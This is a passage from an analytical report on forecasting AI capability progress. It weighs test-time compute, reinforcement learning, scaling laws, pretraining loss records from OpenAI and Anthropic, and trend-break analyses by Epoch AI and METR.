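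Sampling can replace much more training compute when a program can test the candidates. AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for programming contests, discards programs that fail the example tests in the problem. In the results that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a version with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples, although the larger version had used about 100 times the training compute. Each sample from the small version takes roughly a thirtieth as much computation, so it needed only about 33 times the total run-time computation. Under the trade-off that Jones found in Hex, the same saving in training would have required about 230 times the run-time computation.

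### Run-time computation against a larger model

These results from 2022 left open whether a developer with a fixed budget should train a larger model or let a smaller one use more computation when answering. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, tested this on PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model, with 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They tried two ways of using the extra computation. In the first, the model revised its own answer several times in a row. In the second, a verifier scored each step of a solution, and a search program followed the most promising steps.

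Neither method was best for every question. Snell and colleagues had the model attempt each question 2,048 times and sorted the questions into five levels by how often it succeeded. Revision suited easy questions, where the first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder questions did better with many fresh attempts or a search. When they chose the method by difficulty, they could use about a quarter of the computation and still match the usual practice of picking the best of many attempts. They did not count the computation needed to measure difficulty, which would be substantial if a user had to run 2,048 attempts first.

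They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered once, and gave both the same total computation over training and use. How much extra work this allows the small model depends on how much the developer expects people to use it. By the usual approximation, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and answering takes 2. If *X* is the number of training tokens and *Y* the number of tokens the large model will write over its lifetime, the small model can spend *k* times as many tokens on each question, where

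$$k = 14 + 39\,\frac{X}{Y}$$

If the model generates a tenth as many tokens as it was trained on, *k* is about 400. It falls to about 18 if the model generates ten times as many tokens as it was trained on, because the compute saved on training is spread over far more answers.

When little use was expected, the small model often did better, even on some hard questions. With heavy use, it kept its advantage only on easy questions. On the hardest questions, extra run-time computation barely helped, and spending compute on pretraining was more effective. The two kinds of compute are therefore only partly interchangeable. A single conversion rate, like the one that worked in Hex, would overstate how much run-time computation helps on problems the model almost never solves.

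For the experiment, Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to revise and check answers, because even the strongest models of the time could not do either reliably. They expected later models to learn these skills in ordinary training.

### Reinforcement learning on one base model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed soon afterwards that reinforcement learning could produce such skills. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it on problems whose answers a program could check. They gave it no human examples of reasoning.

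For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each correct one earned a reward. The training method compares every answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for answer *i*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. *A<sub>i</sub>* is then +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

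Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and about 5.3 million answers in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and reached 86.7 percent with majority voting. The run used about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000 in rental costs. That is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, though it excludes the base model and the preliminary experiments.

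During training, the model began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The score of 77.9 percent therefore came from both reinforcement learning and inference compute.

Some of the AIME problems could have been in the pretraining text, which ran to July 2024. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is a better test because it took place later. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but more conventional post-training, scored 43.2 percent on it, and the finished R1 model scored 78.8 percent, a difference that memorization can't explain.

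The results also differ from those of Snell and colleagues on hard problems. On the three easiest of MATH's five levels, DeepSeek's model quickly reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there. On the hardest level it climbed from about 55 to 90 percent. Snell and colleagues defined difficulty by their model's failures, while DeepSeek used human labels, so the levels are not the same. But a forecaster who concluded in August 2024 that thinking longer would mainly help with easy problems would have been wrong within five months. The earlier experiment tested a model that had barely learned to use extra computation.

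Later experiments vary the length of reasoning directly. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 MATH problems. They compared single chains of reasoning, with limits from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, against majority voting over answers of fixed length. One long chain was more accurate than voting for the same number of tokens. But because a computer can generate the samples in parallel, voting was more accurate for the same waiting time and could reach a given accuracy 1.6 times faster.

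The measured value of more inference compute depends on whether researchers count tokens or seconds, and on how they plot scores against compute. In *SETS* (2025), a study of models that check and correct their own answers, each point on the curve is the best score that any tested setting achieved on that dataset within that compute budget. Users who have to choose their settings in advance will usually score somewhat lower.

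### Tools and scaffolds

Wei and colleagues also ran a small experiment that almost completely isolates the effect of a tool. They took the chains of thought the models had already written, used a Python program to redo the arithmetic, and carried the corrected numbers through to the final answer. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, this raised the score of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, from 12.5 to 28.3 percent. The largest PaLM model gained less than one point because it seldom got the arithmetic wrong.

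The effect of scaffolds is harder to isolate because they usually also use more computation. An early comparison tested two scaffolds, both using GPT-3.5, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning and looking things up, scored 32. LATS, which explores several courses of action and returns to the promising ones, scored 71.

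Davidson and colleagues tried to express those 39 points as training compute. GPT-4 had scored 15 points above GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the compute, so 39 points would correspond to 10<sup>39/15</sup>, or about 400 times. They call this estimate very uncertain because it extrapolates from only two data points. Their estimate for coding is safer. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a plain prompt, so the gain is more than 10 times. But LATS considers 5 options at each of up to 8 steps and calls the model twice for each option, which makes up to 80 calls per problem, so part of what looks like better software is more inference compute.

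Some tasks have no *C′* to estimate, because a model that can only write text can't do them at any size. In 2023, for example, researchers connected GPT-4 to a web search, technical manuals and laboratory equipment, and the resulting system could plan and carry out chemical syntheses.

These results are from 2023, when scaffolds had to supply most of what an agent needed. Developers have since used training to supply some of it. R1 could not use tools at its release, but Guo and colleagues thought this would be easy to fix by building a *reinforcement learning environment*, a set of tasks in which the model can act and a program can reward success. Training can also make an older technique useless. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved GPT-3's performance on one benchmark by as much as increasing its training compute more than 26-fold, but it consistently lowered R1's scores.

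### Training data

The clearest experiment on data kept training compute fixed and varied how it was split between model size and amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published a scaling law that favoured large models. Under this law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed it, and most large models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

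Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses to

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. This splits the compute term of a simple scaling law in two. One part of the avoidable loss comes from a model that is too small and the other from too little text. Since compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, each budget has a best division between them. By this method and two others, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow about equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for ten times the compute.

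The researchers tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute budget as for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which was over 7 points higher than Gopher's score.

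The 2020 scaling law was wrong partly because of how the experiments handled the *learning rate*, which sets how much a model changes at each training step. Developers gradually reduce this rate during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all runs and measured some losses partway through, before the rate had come down. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship bends slightly at larger sizes. The scaling law is the firmest step of a compute-based forecast, yet this one contained an error that affected how the field spent its money for two years.

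Whether Chinchilla counts as progress by another route depends on which measure the forecast was anchored on. A forecast based on parameter count would have ranked Chinchilla well below Gopher because it would have missed the gains from more training data. A forecast based on training compute would have rated the two models as equal and underestimated the return on that compute, which is closer to misjudging the rate of progress than to missing a route.

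Developers didn't keep following this advice either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the popular version of the rule as 20 tokens per parameter and explains that it only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who also pay to run the model now train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends, often accepting a higher loss than the same training compute could achieve in exchange for a model that is cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 400 for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses at a time. It has 671 billion parameters in total, so the old ratio doesn't transfer exactly, but the shift towards more text per parameter is clear.

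InstructGPT showed in the same year how much a small amount of well-chosen data could improve a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) kept the architecture of GPT-3 and tuned it on human data. The model first learned to imitate about 13,000 demonstrations. Then people compared its answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained InstructGPT to give answers that the second model scored highly. The tuning took about 0.3 percent of the pretraining compute. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

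That result measures what Ouyang and colleagues had trained for. Davidson and colleagues report that the tuned models improved little or not at all on many standard language benchmarks, though the small version beat the large GPT-3 on three of them. Forecasters who watched parameter counts in 2022 therefore missed a great deal of progress in how useful people would find the models, but much less in the models' general knowledge.

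More recent training data often comes from models themselves. To train the final version of R1, DeepSeek had an earlier version attempt a large set of problems several times and kept only the correct, readable solutions, about 600,000 of them. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work. Smaller models fine-tuned on this collection, without reinforcement learning, reasoned better than the versions their developers had released. Once a model trained with a lot of compute has a skill, other models can acquire it with little training compute.

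The choice of environments has a similar effect on which skills improve. DeepSeek's problem set included 26,000 mathematics questions with definite answers but no proofs, because a program couldn't easily check those. It included a lot of contest programming but little practical software engineering, because each test took too long. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, V3 reached the 59th percentile of human competitors and R1 reached the 96th. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, the score rose only from 42.0 to 49.2 percent. A forecaster could not have predicted this difference from training compute alone.

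### Dependence on the base model

People who anchor on training compute or loss have a good answer to these experiments. A technique needs a pretrained model to work on, and if it helps stronger models more, it multiplies the effect of pretraining rather than replacing it. The Interconnects blog post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* makes this argument at length and takes a view of post-training much like Pachocki's. In one of its examples, better post-training raised the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while most of the pretraining stayed the same. By this account, progress comes quickly on a given base model, but a larger base has room for more progress.

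DeepSeek's method shows one reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model already produces some of the time. On a question that V3-Base solved 15.6 percent of the time, a group of 16 answers would have about a 93 percent chance of including a correct one. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, that chance would be under 2 percent, and training would hardly begin. Guo and colleagues also credit the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text, which lets the model produce plausible candidate answers.

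The scores from 2022 allow a rough test of whether gains grow with the base model. Percentage points are a bad unit for this because the same improvement changes a score less when it is near 0 or 100 percent. The figures in brackets therefore give each change on the scale underlying the ECI's S-curve, where a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts as 1.

| Technique and benchmark | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
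|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | PaLM 8B: 4.9 to 4.1 (−0.2) | PaLM 62B: 9.6 to 29.9 (+1.4) | PaLM 540B: 17.9 to 56.9 (+1.8) |
| Majority voting, GSM8K | UL2 20B: 4.1 to 7.3 (+0.6) | LaMDA 137B: 17.1 to 27.7 (+0.6) | PaLM 540B: 56.5 to 74.4 (+0.8) |
| Calculator, SVAMP | UL2 20B: 12.5 to 28.3 (+1.0) | LaMDA 137B: 37.5 to 42.1 (+0.2) | PaLM 540B: 79.0 to 79.8 (+0.05) |

Chain of thought fits the argument well, since it slightly hurt the smallest model and helped the largest most. Majority voting gave similar gains at every size. Contrary to the argument, the calculator helped larger models less, because it made up for a weakness they no longer had. Techniques that draw out an ability help more as the base model improves, while those that repair a defect help less. The argument therefore holds for reasoning, which has produced the largest recent gains, but not for every technique.

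A forecast that tracks only the base model can miss gains from better prompting. Wei and colleagues got PaLM's 540-billion-parameter version to 56.9 percent on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, which added eight worked examples to the prompt. Between the 62-billion and 540-billion versions, scores rose 8 points with ordinary prompting and 27 with chain of thought. Someone who followed only the ordinary scores would have ranked the two models correctly but underestimated the improvement by a factor of about three. A straight line through those scores reaches 56.9 percent only with about 26,000 times more training compute, though a line based on two points is crude and this one was probably too pessimistic.

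## What the laboratories' records of pretraining loss show

The experiments with PaLM and DeepSeek's model each compared one base model with and without a technique. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 allow a similar comparison across several years of commercial models. They provide a natural experiment, in which one factor happens to stay nearly constant while others change. On 22 November, Pachocki released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve and compared loss with scores on a capability index.

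The figures test pretraining loss as an indicator by showing what someone who could see the losses would have concluded from them. They don't measure any forecaster's actual record. Laboratories rarely share loss data, as Kaplan notes, so outside forecasters had to rely on estimates of training compute.

### Rising scores at constant loss

The table gives the values from Kaplan's article as reported by a Japanese news site in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability index is the AECI, Anthropic's in-house counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measured loss on its own code, so the OpenAI and Claude losses are not comparable.

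| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 12 points above GPT-4.5 and 22 above GPT-4o, but a ranking based only on pretraining loss would have put GPT-4.5 first and the other three OpenAI models in a tie.

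Loss did matter, since GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, o3's 0.002 reduction in loss from GPT-4o would account for less than one point of its 22-point gain. The rate comes from a single pair of models whose post-training may also have differed, but no reasonable correction would make a 0.002 reduction account for most of the gain.

Loss doesn't reflect these gains because the model must predict each token without first working through the problem. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's loss. The comparison can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of longer thinking, because o1 and o3 had both.

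Kaplan chose these examples to illustrate a weakness of loss, and the index belongs to Kaplan's company, Anthropic, so an outside check on two of the scores is useful. On its own index, Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06, with a 90 percent interval for o3 of 145.34 to 148.51. Anthropic's value for o1 is almost identical, and its value for o3 is slightly above Epoch AI's range. Using Epoch AI's numbers would shrink the gap between o1 and o3 from 6.5 points to 4.4, but a rise of that size with almost no change in loss would still support Kaplan's argument.

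The examples don't show how much progress loss leaves out in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for 19 reasoning models whose developers had published the weights. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. With the weights available, Ivanov could measure every base model's loss on the same texts and correct for differences in how models split text into tokens. A linear model then predicted the ECI score of each finished model:

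$$\text{ECI} \approx a + bL + ct$$

Here *L* is the base model's loss, *t* is the release date in years, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. The constant *c* is the yearly gain among models with the same base loss, and its estimate is 6.9 points (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of that gain (35 to 75 percent) did not depend on lower loss.

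The date term captures every improvement over time other than loss, so Ivanov's estimate doesn't isolate post-training. It also leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, because all 19 models in the sample were already reasoning models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate still gives a more balanced picture than Kaplan's examples, since loss accounts for roughly half of the progress.

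### The reversal in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to figures from Pachocki reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but had nearly the same loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. GPT-4.5 was an exception to this plateau because it was larger. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI has since trained models with losses below 0.8.

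Cotra and Denain fitted to the series for METR two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about 4 to about 10, depending on how METR fits the trend.

The earlier slope averages a sudden improvement and a long plateau. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. If the fit started at GPT-4, the earlier line would probably be flatter and the acceleration would look larger. Few of the 13 models came after the breakpoint, and METR left OpenAI's newest, unreleased model out of the fit, so the change of direction is much more certain than the factor of seven. The timing of the change is also approximate, because the chart places models by release or evaluation date, which can be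 months after pretraining.

Anyone who concluded in 2025 that pretraining no longer mattered would have missed this change. OpenAI's gain of more than 20 index points with almost no change in loss was reasonable evidence for that view. Raschka, however, argued that year that pretraining was not plateauing, only getting less attention than reinforcement learning and scaffolds. According to Pachocki, groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76.

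METR looked for an acceleration at the corresponding time in the ECI and in its own METR Capability Index (MCI) and found none in either. By contrast, Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, while OpenAI's loss stayed flat.

A rough calculation shows why the missing break is surprising. If each unit of reduction in loss added as many index points as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the frontier as a whole. Even a third of the 56-point gain would roughly double that pace if other sources of progress continued as before. Either a given fall in loss now adds much less capability, other sources of progress have slowed, or part of the fall reflects how OpenAI measured loss.

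### A shift between two sources of capability

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December. As the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they argue that models differ in the quality of their base model and in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning for longer before they answer. Benchmark scores depend on both, because the ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, while loss reflects only the quality of the base model.

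If the balance between better base models and better use of output tokens shifts, capability can rise steadily while pretraining loss falls faster or slower. Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year. In one year, 13 points might come from better use of output tokens and 2 from a better base model. The next year, 5 might come from better use of output tokens and 10 from a better base model. Loss would fall much faster in the second year, but the index would rise at the same rate.

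This explanation fits both 2024 and 2026, but it requires gains from longer reasoning to have slowed at about the time that pretraining improved. That would be a striking coincidence if the two were independent, but they may not be. OpenAI divides limited compute and research time between them, so shifting effort from one to the other would speed up one and slow the other. METR offers the explanation as a possibility in a note, and it reviews notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

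Researchers could test the explanation by giving the same models benchmarks that strictly limit how much a model may write before answering. If Kinniment and colleagues are right, scores under that limit should have risen slowly from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and sharply in 2026. If those scores show no break in 2026 either, the explanation would be doubtful.

### A backlog of pretraining research

Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers another explanation for why OpenAI's loss began to fall so fast. gw argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model internally named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint.

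On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then used computing capacity that it previously could not use. gw estimates that five to six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs last three to four months, which would have left time for another large run. gw does not claim that this account is certain, but accepts it by default unless there is a better explanation.

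The backlog explanation matters for forecasts because a company can use up a backlog only once. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.69 in about five months at the recent rate, but in more than three years at the earlier rate. Pachocki thinks a similarly large number of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which would sustain the faster rate for longer than a single backlog would.

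METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, possibly in part because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That difference is what one would expect if OpenAI had built up an unusually large backlog. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic, so something the two companies share, such as better data or faster research, may also have contributed.

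### The risk of a measurement artefact

The shape of OpenAI's curve may also be an artefact of how the company measured loss, as Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries. OpenAI tested every model on code, and developers have put more emphasis on code in recent training. A newer model could therefore improve more on OpenAI's test than at predicting text in general. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data, which adds to the uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that the shape is an artefact but considers it possible.

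Ivanov's measurements weaken Ord's objection. Losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, were strongly correlated, and the choice among them barely changed the estimate of 52 percent. But Ivanov tested open models and did not examine the 2026 acceleration. OpenAI could settle Ord's objection by publishing its losses on texts other than code.

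The plateau may also hide some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between the two and the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose that a file contains 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new system splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 900, but its average rises to 1.00, which makes it look worse. The change would not affect comparisons among later models that split text in the same way, such as GPT-4o and o1.

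Loss can also be high for reasons that hardly affect what a model can do. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on any text containing that letter would be infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable in other ways. Because of such effects, and because the two companies use separate datasets, outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels.

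### GPT-5 and training compute

Training compute would also have misled a forecaster in 2025. OpenAI very likely used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch's estimate covers only the final training run. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

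Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to how little compute developers had been using for post-training. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much for pretraining. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less. Epoch AI estimates that developers could use these methods to match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training as before. The factor of ten is rough because the data are limited and the benefit varies by benchmark.

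These savings don't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says this would have taken more experiments, training data and time than OpenAI had. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, including Anthropic, whose models were consistently better at coding.

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. A forecaster who assumed that more training compute always makes a better model would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker, and would have missed a gain that came from a change in post-training that total compute did not reflect.

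AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* correctly anticipated the new route, expecting GPT-5 to combine a base model with reasoning training, but it greatly overestimated the compute. It expected the base to be about as large as GPT-4.5's and OpenAI to spend around $2 billion on compute, or 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Epoch AI's rough figure for GPT-4.5 is slightly under $500 million, and it thinks GPT-5 used less compute than that model.

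Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months. After that, developers could sustain a similar growth rate only by greatly increasing their total budgets.

GPT-6 has since come out, and OpenAI's loss chart includes GPT-6.2. The chart plots loss against time, so it does not settle whether the forecast was right. Raschka would still like to see the data plotted against training compute. The fall in loss supports part of Epoch AI's reasoning, since OpenAI evidently returned to improving pretraining, but it is weaker evidence that the final training run grew.

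Compute alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, as the historical pattern for half a generation suggests, that increase lowered the loss by roughly 0.034. At the same rate, going from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.8 would take about 170 times more compute, or more if the curve flattens. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or only 25-fold over two years. Unless the drop is partly an artefact, better data and methods must have contributed a great deal. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

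## Capability trends and estimates of what drove them

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, when its pretraining loss was barely falling. If reinforcement learning and longer thinking mattered as much as the laboratories' records suggest, capability measures should have started rising faster around then.

### Testing for a break

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

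Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five curve upwards, and the steepest, a hyperbola, becomes infinite on a definite date. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on data from the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

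The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models start with a jump and then improve two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on single measures, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than of its current speed. In newer figures from Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

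This test was easier than real forecasting because Epoch AI already knew to fit a separate trend line to reasoning models. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no such models to fit. The term "reasoning models" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning, and the study can't separate their effects.

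WeirdML scores showed no break in trend. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. A forecaster who followed only WeirdML would have seen steady progress through the shift to reasoning models, the largest change of method in years. But the record includes only about a year of scores from before that shift, which may be too little to reveal a break.

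### A date that looks too early

In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. That seems to count against reasoning models as the cause, but a jump in the data can produce the same result. Suppose scores rise at rate *a*, jump by *J* points on some date, and then rise at the faster rate *b*. If a researcher fits two lines that have to meet, they meet too early, by

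$$\frac{J}{b-a}$$

years. With rates of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of 4 points moves the apparent break six months back. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored about 4 points more than the best non-reasoning model of that month. The early date is therefore what one would expect if reasoning models caused both a jump and a faster rise.

Ho and colleagues also placed the break in April 2024. On their own scale, the best models gained 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year after it. They found that a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have been only slightly too low over the next year, even though they deliberately chose the worst possible starting date. When the rate of progress doubles, a forecast that assumes the old rate predicts that models will take twice as long to reach each level as they really do, which is a modest error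 over a few months but a serious one over five years.

### How reliable an alarm would be

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect an acceleration while it was under way. They created artificial records in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled, and with moderate noise the method detected the change within two to three months. It also raised an alarm in 38 percent of the records that contained no acceleration. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method never missed one, it would flag the 10 real cases in 100 periods and about 34 others, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right.

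Ho and colleagues set their rule to flag speed-ups of at least 2 times, but the speed-up in the real data was 1.95 times, so the rule would not have flagged reasoning models. Lowering the threshold would catch that change but produce even more false alarms, so they recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

### Time horizons

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3 times a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a factor of ten a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

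The ECI gives similar results. When Ho and colleagues convert their capability scores into time horizons, their two rates correspond to horizons that double every 6.4 months before the break and every 3.3 months after it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they fitted the conversion formula to METR's own horizons.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute budgets and developers could no longer expand it so cheaply. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the prediction extends through 2027.

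The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate would change if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked for the data needed to check this.

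Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. Horizons would have grown unusually fast while the best models were crossing that range, which may also have exaggerated growth up to 2024. But the best models had reached an hour by March 2025, so this can't explain fast growth since then.

### Objections to the acceleration

The three Epoch AI measures that show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, and laboratories have worked hard on them. Progress in law, management or experimental science may have sped up less. Epoch AI makes this point and would like to add benchmarks from other fields.

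The three measures also overlap. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index, and all three measures rely on many of the same models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be. Several measures could rise together if developers trained models to do well on a popular kind of benchmark question, or if evaluators began giving models more time to think.

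A claim of acceleration also depends on the sizes of the gaps between models, which the ECI measures less reliably than the models' order. Progress on tasks with checkable answers probably did accelerate in 2024, since the change appears when progress is measured in either of two quite different units, but the amount is less certain.

### One speed-up per company

The industry-wide trend combines companies that adopted reasoning training at different times. nostalgebraist separated them and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, when its rate also roughly doubled and its models caught up.

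Scores published by Epoch AI can be used as a check. The rates below are rough because they use only the first and last model of each period.

| Company | First and last model | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2024 to April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February to October 2024 | 12 |
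| Anthropic | The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 | September 2025 to May 2026 | 16 |
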